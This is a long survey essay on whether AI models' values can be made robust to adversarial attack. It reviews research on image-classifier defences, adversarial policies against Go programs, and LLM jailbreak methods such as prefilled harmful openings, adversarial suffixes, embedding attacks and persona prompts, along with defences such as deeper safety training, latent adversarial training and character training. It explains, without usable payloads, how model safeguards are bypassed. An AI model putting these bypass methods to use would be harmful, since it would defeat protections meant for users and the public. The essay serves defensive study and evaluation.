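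The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for a large n. Then a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for some prompt x, and print that x. The program would need only some instructions of fixed length and the number n, which takes about 20 bits when n = 1,000,000. It would therefore be far shorter than n bits yet output x, which contradicts the proof. So the checker can't prove any such statement for a large n, although infinitely many are true.

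This is a classic result of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and the reasoning is sound, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion. The unprovable truths are about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter doesn't need that information. For example, if a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb", anyone can see whether a prompt breaks the rule by reading it, even if nobody can prove how short a program could print it.

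A filter also doesn't have to prove that a prompt is harmful before blocking it. It can block every prompt that it can't show to be safe, or block every prompt. The conclusion is meant to hold for any policy, so blocking every prompt is a counterexample.

Vassilev also gives a version for models that limit prompt length. For these models, a table could in principle list every prompt and whether to block it. A program only slightly longer than a prompt can also print that prompt, so for a large enough n the statement about program length is false for every x. Vassilev counts this as a case in which the theorem holds, because no checker can prove a false statement, but the theorem was supposed to supply a true statement that no checker can prove. The argument can still work for smaller values of n, though it remains an argument about compression.

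His practical observations are more persuasive than the theorem. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a filter often lacks the context to tell which. This is a real difficulty, but it comes from ambiguity and missing information, not from Gödel's theorem.

### Certificates for small neighbourhoods

Some theorems favour the defender. Certified robustness is a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated perturbation set alters the model's answer. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant L, which here is the most points the winning class's lead over the runner-up can lose per unit of change to the input. If the lead is m points, no change smaller than m/L can alter the answer. For example, with a lead of 2 and an L of 4, the answer stays the same under every change smaller than 0.5. Unlike testing, a certificate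 covers every attack within the stated set, including those nobody has invented yet.

Certification has limited reach, however. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the early methods worked only for certain classifiers, in one case with only two layers, or for sufficiently small perturbations. They also covered only the training images, and the robustness often failed to carry over to new ones. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes how to turn an accurate classifier into a provably robust one, but on the concentric spheres the guarantee covers smaller changes than the best possible classifier would withstand. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input, whether or not that answer is correct.

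In principle, one could certify a text request by running the model on every permitted change to it. For a request of 50 tokens and the same vocabulary of 48,262, there are about 2.4 million ways to replace one token, which is feasible to check, but nearly three trillion ways to replace two. Checking every twenty-token suffix is infeasible, and an attacker who tells the model a long story goes even further outside the set of changes one could check. Input-level value robustness would require a certificate for every input.

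### What "must" can mean for a useful model

The program that always refuses is useless, so people who believe that values must be exploitable can fairly say they meant useful models. But being useful doesn't by itself make a system exploitable either. A developer could build a system that answers 10,000 approved questions, matched word for word, and refuses everything else. Many people would find it useful, and no input would make it cause harm.

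The serious version of the claim concerns models that handle an open-ended range of requests, most of which nobody has checked. Such a model has to generalise, so it will probably make some errors, and it has to adapt to its context, which may let a prompt strengthen a bad component. Given these two facts, the theorems provide reason to expect bad inputs, but a proof would also have to show that training can't reduce the errors or the bad component to zero. The ellipsoid network did reach zero errors, though on a far simpler task.

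Whatever its values, a useful model will sometimes help a liar whose message is identical to an honest nurse's, and this kind of failure is unavoidable.

Even if a theorem proved that bad inputs exist, an attacker would still have to find one, and the theorems differ in how much they help with that.

| Result | Kind of input | How the proof locates a bad input |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points on a sphere | It doesn't, though gradient search found errors |
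| Wolf and colleagues | Text | The bad component, or an imitation of it, writes the prompt |
| Hsu and Lai | Free vectors | By solving linear equations, given the weights and the desired function |
| Jiang and Haghtalab | Free vectors | It doesn't |
| Ball and colleagues | Text | The proof designs the prompt and the model together |
| Vassilev | Text | It doesn't |

Only the theorem of Wolf and colleagues offers a practical way to find text that works on a real trained model, and it depends on a bad component that post-training may or may not leave behind. Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that the difficulty of the search will protect anyone, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most others, an attacker needs only a few successes, and the number of jailbreaks in circulation suggests that computation is rarely the obstacle. Their judgement is reasonable for the models people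 have attacked so far. But the search may not stay easy, and none of these theorems puts an upper limit on how much computation it could require after better training.

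## What a decade of defences in image recognition and Go predicts

None of the theorems limits how difficult better training could make an attacker's search. Researchers have been trying to make that search difficult for image classifiers since 2013, and no other field has a longer record of such attempts. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many of these defences, reviewed the record for alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example is an altered photograph of a cat that a leading classifier labelled guacamole. As Carlini says, nobody has a reason to cause this particular mistake, but it seemed to point to a weakness in machine learning generally.

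### Most defences failed when others tested them

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples in 2014. The best-defended classifiers still use a stronger version of this adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Most alternatives later failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they stopped attackers from following the gradient but left the adversarial examples in place.

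Thermometer encoding, a defence proposed at that conference, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ten ones and zeros. In an example from Carlini's slides, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a brightness of 0.13 becomes two ones followed by eight zeros. Making the pixel slightly brighter usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the picture. But the attacker can compute a gradient through a smooth approximation of this step, use it to alter the picture, and test the result on the real classifier. If a defence alters pictures at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. According to Schwinn and colleagues, a few principles like these were enough to break most defences.

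Developers responded by designing attacks against their own defences before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they examined, even though the developers had tested each one this way. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated.

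Carlini demonstrated a more recent failure in his talk. A defence from a top computer-security conference had 92% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and its developers' own attack raised that to 100% on the subset he tested. An attack is meant to lower accuracy, so this one was evidently going in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

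Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, list three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, certification and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing trains a classifier on noisy pictures, then combines its answers for perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new picture. Certification and smoothing offer mathematical guarantees. Adversarial training is supported only by testing, and Zhang and colleagues say it is the only such defence that nobody has broken.

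### The record on CIFAR-10

The leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the best accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The network of Mądry and colleagues was 45.8% accurate in 2017, against a somewhat weaker attack. Carlini says that in 2020, extending a straight line through the results would have given about 90% by the time of his talk, some four years later. The actual record was about 71% in 2023, 73.71% in April 2024 and 75.28% that June.

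*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 98 models on this leaderboard in July 2026. None was newer than 2024, and the top score was still 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the 73.71% model first, a difference of only about a point and a half. The 75.28% model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, so an attacker can turn about one in five of its correct answers into errors.

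Defended classifiers are still less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on CIFAR-10, while the ten most robust classifiers average 93.65%. In 2017 the defended network built by Mądry and colleagues scored only 87.3%, so defended classifiers have become more accurate both with and without an attack. At least part of the early loss of accuracy must therefore have come from the training methods of the time, rather than from an unavoidable trade-off like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their toy problem.

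The latest improvement, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), adds a step at many points inside the finished 73.71% model, with no further training. When an internal value is close to its average over the training pictures, the step replaces it with that average. Otherwise it leaves the value unchanged. Amini and colleagues reason that small deviations carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit. This fits the superposition account, in which thousands of tiny nudges add up to a false "gibbon". But the step also has a gradient of zero near the average, so some of the gain may come from making attacks harder to compute. The same method set records of 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255.

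### What more computing power would buy

The 73.71% model came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether the problem was unsolved simply because nobody had used enough computing power. They trained networks on 233 combinations of model and dataset, using CIFAR-10-style pictures from image generators, and fitted formulas for the loss. With pictures of perfect quality, the simplest version is

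$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Under this fit, the best model size grows as the 0.48 power of the available computation and the best amount of data as the 0.52 power. With 100 times as much computation, the best model is therefore about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as much data. Earlier record holders had used models too large for their data. By correcting this and training with more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues improved the record by about three points.

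The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Training the 73.71% model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments and assume the same training method. They are good evidence that scaling up that method won't solve the problem, but they don't show that a better method couldn't.

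Bartoldson and colleagues then had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify all 2,629 pictures that had fooled their model. If we assume that the three people would also have recognised the 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the formula levels off. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

They judged 727 of the pictures to be invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, such as seeing a deer where there had been a horse. Invalid pictures aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, since the right answer has changed. Without them, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

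The estimate of 90.46% is a ceiling for this benchmark, but it doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network, not the people rating the pictures. The sample was also very small, with three raters from one team. The close match with the formula may be partly a coincidence, because the attack would have produced different pictures against a different network. Still, the invalid pictures show that a model can fall short of a perfect score without making a mistake.

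### One defence, from the claim to the correction

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (August 2024) proposed a defence that used no adversarial training but appeared to match the best results. They reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Their classifier takes several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added, and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog.

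Averaging the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the rest. Suppose that two layers score dog and car at (5, 3) and (4, 2), while an attack has pushed a third to (0, 20). The averages are 3 for dog and 8.3 for car, so the answer would be car. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead used CrossMax, which first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, giving (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then shifts each class's scores across the layers in the same way, which changes nothing here. Finally, it ranks each class's scores and takes one from partway down. If it takes the second-highest, dog gets 0 and car gets −2, so the answer is dog.

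The researchers also started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise the defended network's score for a class. Recognisable features of that class appeared, whereas the same process on an ordinary network produces something that looks like noise. Other robust networks were already known to produce recognisable features, so this seemed to confirm the result.

Fort argued that vision is a small version of AI alignment. People can't write down exactly how they recognise a tortoise, or exactly what they value, so they teach machines both through examples. The machines agree with people very well on average, but an attacker can still find failures that nobody would meet by chance. Vision is narrower and has established tests, so Fort expected it to be much easier to solve than alignment, and thought researchers would have to solve it first. He dismissed adversarial training as a way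 of patching mistakes one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence. They first tested the original attack on a modified version of the network in which they had made sure that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked. They then built a stronger attack in stages and tried it on 100 pictures from each dataset:

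| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a version without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these techniques was new. Removing CrossMax while computing the attack made it much more effective, because CrossMax had obscured the gradient. The recognisable features were real but were poor evidence of robustness.

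The first version of this re-evaluation contained a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the changes could grow with every stage. Fort found the bug and reported in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that some changes had reached 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang and colleagues then published the corrected figures above.

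Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under a correct attack, and that such attacks often change pictures in ways that make sense to people. The first claim is compatible with the corrected results, since 11% is better than an undefended network would manage. But 11% is much worse than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also described larger models, some with adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't test because the models weren't public.

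Fort's analogy never depended on the defence, so the defence's failure doesn't refute it. If anything, the failure gives more reason to worry about alignment. Capable researchers using the standard tests overestimated the defence by about 50 points, and other experts then made a large mistake in the opposite direction. They could resolve the matter within months because anyone can check whether a pixel has changed by more than 8/255, but there is no comparable check for an attack on a language model's values.

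### Go programs that amateurs could have beaten

Go seems a much better place to look for robustness. The best programs play far better than any human, an opponent can choose only among legal moves, and the programs learn to win against a hostile opponent. The strongest open-source program, KataGo, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

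Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although human amateurs can beat it. In its usual strategy, the cyclic attack, the program lets KataGo form a ring around some of the program's stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it still predicts with high confidence that it will win many moves after it has irreversibly lost. One of the researchers learned to beat KataGo by hand with the same attack.

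Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the cyclic attack to its training games. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. Finally, they built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. For each defence, they then trained new adversaries:

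| Defence | Adversary's strategy | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | New trick with two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained from an early adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
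| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After each of the nine rounds, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just trained against. But the next adversary usually found another version of the cyclic attack, with a different size or arrangement of stones. People who understand the attack find these versions about equally easy to defend against. The network apparently learned to handle particular patterns without learning the general rule, even though it plays better than any person in ordinary games.

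New adversaries also took fairly little computation to train. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of what was spent on the defender. Tseng and colleagues are still somewhat hopeful, because defending against any fixed attack took much less computation than finding it. In their nine rounds, the attacker used 18 times as much as the defender. A faster way to produce varied attacks might therefore make adversarial training much more effective, though they haven't shown that it would.

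### Whether people have the same weakness

Fort thinks human vision shows that robust image recognition is possible, and believes that in general no small change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket. Some researchers suspect they could find such changes if they could compute gradients through a person's brain.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite several studies of whether adversarial images also fool people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that changes computed on ordinary networks can mislead people who see a picture for only around 40 to 60 milliseconds. With more time, people weren't fooled. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle changes designed for machines also influence human perception, though swaying people's answers slightly is very different from making them mistake one object for another. Gaziv and colleagues found in the same year that people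 are easier to fool if the attacker computes the change on an adversarially trained network, and that extra time doesn't always help with those pictures.

These findings count against Fort's view, but perhaps only slightly. If an altered horse looks like a deer to everyone, however long they look, it is reasonable to say that the picture now shows a deer, because human judgement determines the right answer in these experiments. The mistakes people made during brief exposures are clearer evidence of a weakness, because a longer look would have corrected them. Nobody can compute an attack through a whole human brain, so Fort's claim about what such an attacker would find remains untested.

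### From images to language models

Carlini advised an audience of alignment researchers to make sure that solving adversarial examples was not a prerequisite for their goals, because "if it is, you're going to lose." His field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on that one small problem. He warned that alignment is harder and that there may be less time to solve it.

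In February 2025, Rando, Zhang and colleagues warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". When they presented the paper at the ICML conference in 2026, they had retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* and changed "may fail" to "may be failing". They accept that newer language models are harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

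Much of their concern is about measurement. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and an attack can fool the judge as well as the model under test. A developer could also use the same judge inside the defence to block every reply it considers harmful, which would give the defence a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful replies. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers often can't repeat a test. Schwinn and colleagues fear the same cycle of flawed defences and later corrections, and recommend measuring specific kinds of harm separately instead of combining them into one score.

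Most new defences in image recognition turned out to be much weaker than their developers believed, even though the task had an objective right answer and a precise limit on how much an attacker could change the image. This is a strong reason to expect that first reports about language models will be no more reliable. It is weaker evidence about how robust a language model could eventually become, because defending a language model differs in important ways from defending an image classifier.

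The first difference is that someone attacking a language model can usually write any text, but has no smooth gradient to follow. Answering a question after his talk, Carlini said that language models might be much easier to defend, since a text may contain only a thousand or so words from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. But the number of possible inputs doesn't favour the defender, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of a thousand tokens and only 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 picture. If language models are easier to defend, it is because attackers have more trouble searching through possible texts, which also makes a defence harder to test. Carlini said that he could evaluate an image defence in two days, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

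Language models are also trained with more computation than image classifiers. By the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues use, training a small Llama model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly 40 times the 10²¹ for their best classifier, and large language models take far more. So nobody has tried to solve the image problem with the resources that companies devote to language models. But the scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that scale alone would improve robustness only slowly, and KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still have weaknesses that people don't have.

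Less effort also went into the problem than the number of papers, 9,000, suggests. Many of them proposed defences that a careful test would have ruled out, and no company stood to lose money if the problem remained unsolved. Rando and colleagues note that the field has since moved on to language models, which may be one reason Bunzel found no leaderboard entries from after 2024. Developers of language models have much stronger reasons to succeed, though attackers have stronger reasons too.

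Language models can reason before they act, whereas an image classifier answers immediately. People made fewer mistakes when they had more time to look at a picture, and more search helped some of the defended Go programs. One adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits per move. But the original cyclic attack beat an undefended KataGo even at ten million visits per move. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it can't easily correct an error that the network repeats in every position. Reasoning in a language model has a similar limitation, because the model uses the same weights to reason as to answer. Reasoning should help most when the model's initial judgement is wrong but further reasoning can detect the mistake.

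A perfect score may be the wrong goal, since some of the remaining errors on the image benchmark are pictures that people also get wrong. For language models, a few harmless failures would matter little, but the success rates that researchers accept for image defences would be far too low, because a user can ask for the same thing in many ways, while an attacker on the benchmark has to use a given picture. If a model resisted 75% of attacks and each attempt were independent, an attacker with five versions of a request would have a 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Carlini compares image defences with computer systems security, where researchers aim for an attack to succeed about once in four billion attempts and consider a system broken at about once in a million.

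Tseng and colleagues suggest a more practical standard, which is how much computation an attacker needs. Their defended Go programs did badly by this standard, because an adversary needed only a few per cent of the computation that had gone into the defence. For a large language model, the same percentage would cost more than almost any individual user could afford, so even that degree of robustness could keep most people from finding an attack themselves. They could still use attacks that others had found, however. A human expert learned to reproduce attacks on the defended Go programs without a computer's help, and anyone who finds a prompt that works on a language model can post it online.

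## Whether deeper training makes values harder to overturn

A successful jailbreak may show only that a model's training was shallow. If so, training that instils the same values more deeply should make them harder to overturn. Experiments can test at least three kinds of depth. A disposition could keep working after the first few words of a reply. It could extend throughout the model's internal representations, so that disturbing some of them doesn't switch it off. Or it could be part of a general character that shows in many situations. Researchers have tried to produce all three kinds, but they tested them against attackers of very different strengths.

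### Refusing after the first few words

A base model, which has had no safety training, will usually answer a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two base models on harmful requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had presumably learned in pre-training that instructions rarely follow an apology. Safety training can therefore do well on ordinary tests even if it teaches a model little more than to open with a refusal.

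Much of it seems to have worked that way. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared what the safety-trained and base models predicted at each position. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. To see why this is a weakness, split the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x into the probability of its first token and the probability of the rest:

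$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the chance that a model starts a harmful answer to one in 10,000, but leaves the chance that it finishes one it has started at 1. The model will almost never give the harmful answer in tests, yet anyone who gets it past the first token will receive all of it. Qi and colleagues suggest why training doesn't lower the second probability. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse partway through, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which hardly ever start harmfully.

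They then wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these together with ordinary requests, and attacked the model before and after fine-tuning. HEx-PHI, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are collections of harmful requests.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
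| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training cost little usefulness. The model's win rate against an older model on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Supplying the opening of a harmful answer is almost exactly the attack the new examples prepared the model for, and its success rate fell by a factor of 13 to 15. The success rate of suffixes found by gradient-guided search fell by a factor of only two to three and a half. Even this smaller drop may overstate the defence's strength, because the search looks for a suffix that makes the model open with agreement, which is a poor target when the model can recover from a bad opening. An attacker who knew about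 the training could search for a suffix that keeps the harmful answer going for longer.

After this training, fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the disposition, though often less completely than in the original model. Six training steps on 100 such examples had raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Later methods affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly preference training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Training in stages raised the average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the reply, which are again the attacks this kind of depth most directly addresses.

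A model partway through a harmful reply may already have the information it needs to stop, even though that information doesn't affect what it writes next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into half-written replies. Activations at the marker clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so more clearly further into the reply. Activations at the ordinary words of the reply gave a much weaker signal. This fits the earlier finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate internal directions.

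Training a model to act on that signal is still a research problem. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (October 2026) examines whether adversarial training can teach a model to correct its own unsafe continuation instead of just learning a stock refusal. According to the paper, current safety-trained models typically refuse harmful requests in ordinary prompts but remain vulnerable to optimised suffixes, altered tokens and paraphrases.

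### Training against disturbed representations

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a language model reliable by repeatedly searching for its failures. The researchers' goal, *high-stakes reliability*, meant avoiding even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use. In their harmless test task, one model continued stories and a second had to catch every continuation in which somebody was injured. People wrote passages meant to slip past the second model, some using software that helped them rewrite the text, and a program paraphrased passages that had already worked. The researchers trained the second model on the results and attacked it again.

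They presented this as an initial project and hoped that later work would make the technique good enough for high-stakes use. As a test of robust values, it was limited from the start in two ways. Human attackers, even with good tools, can explore only a tiny part of the space of texts. The model being trained was also only a filter, so even if it had become perfect, the story-writing model would have been just as likely as before to write injuries to its characters.

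Searching through text is slow because tokens can't change slightly. Developers can avoid this by attacking the activations instead. Let f be the part of the model that turns a request x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into a reply. The attacker adds a disturbance δ to the activations, and the developer trains the weights to produce the approved reply y anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

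*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses pairs of harmless and harmful replies. The attack is projected gradient descent, as in image research, with a limit on the length of the perturbation δ. The method is very close to the adversarial training that has lasted longest as an image defence, but it alters activations instead of pixels.

This training is appealing because every text attack works by changing activations. If a model behaved well under all disturbances up to some size, it would also withstand any prompt whose effect stayed within that size, including prompts nobody has found. The training should also help against superposition, where many tiny nudges add up, because such nudges are among the disturbances the attacker can choose. But the protection covers only the area around the requests used in training. *Adversarial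 Self-Distillation* describes a 2026 method, distributional adversarial training, that tries to widen the coverage by generating new harmful prompts and searching around each one.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives some theoretical support for adversarial training on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. In a simplified transformer, allowing larger disturbances to the embeddings during training lowers the upper bound on the model's error under attacks that alter the actual input. Real chat models are far more complicated, so the result explains why the method can help but does not predict how much.

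The most impressive results come from *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which trains a model to keep its internal activations consistent between plain and disguised requests. The paper tests this method against fixed attack templates and against an attacker trained separately against each model with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Fixed templates: before | Fixed templates: after | Learning attacker: before | Learning attacker: after |
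|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 100% | 14% |

The GPT-OSS row shows how misleading a fixed test can be. Before the extra training, the model resisted nearly 88% of the fixed templates but almost none of the attacks designed specifically against it. After the training it resisted both, which is much better evidence of robustness than most defences have.

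These results still aren't evidence about the worst case. The attacker improved by trial and error, without using the target model's gradients. The success rates are for harmful behaviours the attacker wasn't trained on, so they measure how well its methods transferred. Someone who concentrates on a single request might do better. The test was also small enough that even a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%.

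Attackers with full access have done much better against other models trained at this level. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) proposes a defence based on internal representations and tests it, alongside rival methods, against attackers who can set the input embeddings freely. Without further restrictions, these attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". To tell the defences apart, the researchers had to restrict the attacker to some of the numbers in each embedding, in one setting 112 of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584. In the successful unrestricted attacks, the altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals. These changes resemble the speckle on the panda more closely than a string of twenty strange tokens does, because they are tiny by an obvious measure yet reverse the model's behaviour.

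How much this matters for text is disputable, since no user can type such embeddings. *Training with Honeypots* (November 2026), a defence paper, treats embedding attacks as strong approximations to the worst text attacks and uses them as a stress test. The test is informative mainly when the model passes, because an attacker who fails when free to choose any embedding values would very probably fail with tokens too. A failure leaves open whether some text would work, but it does show that the model has not acquired a value that extends throughout its representations.

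The adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) defeated most of the published defences they tried. That result and the record of image defences are good reasons to wait for other researchers to run hostile tests before relying on a figure like 1%.

### A value that belongs to a character

The hope is that training a model's character will make its values harder to overturn. A model that refuses because of one learned reflex may fail when an adversarial suffix suppresses that reflex, whereas a model that cares about people in every kind of conversation would have many reasons not to hurt them. Large developers already train for character. Anthropic trains its models to have traits such as curiosity and thoughtfulness, and OpenAI trains its models to follow a published specification of how they should behave.

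Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of such training in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malevolent ones. They had a larger model reply as each character, and trained three smaller models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, to favour those replies over their own. They then trained each small model on 12,000 transcripts it had generated by describing itself or talking to a copy of itself.

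To see whether the character was more than an act, the researchers added instructions telling the model to stop role-playing and answer as its real self. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 characters had written each reply. Trained characters held up better against eight such instructions, on average, than characters created by a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or by steering the activations. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its neutral voice and the trained model continued. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the transcripts.

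This is decent evidence that character training changes how a model behaves by default, but it is poor evidence about harm, because the classifier detects a manner of speaking and a model could stay sarcastic while giving dangerous advice. When the researchers asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B where to buy steroids, the original and the trained characters in their example all declined, in different styles. Whatever makes a kind character hard to dislodge would also make the malevolent one hard to dislodge.

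Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a model's character in its activations. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the line from the average role to the model's normal behaviour. The researchers then gave the models 1,100 prompts that told them to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. The prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same questions without a persona.

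Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end made harmful answers rarer, so the position on the axis has some causal influence. Lu and colleagues built a safeguard on this. If v is the direction of the axis and τ a minimum value, they replace the activations h at certain layers with

$$h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

If the model's reading on the axis is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds three units of v to bring it up to 5. If the reading is already above 5, nothing changes. On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this adjustment cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. A starting rate of 80%, for example, would fall to about 32%.

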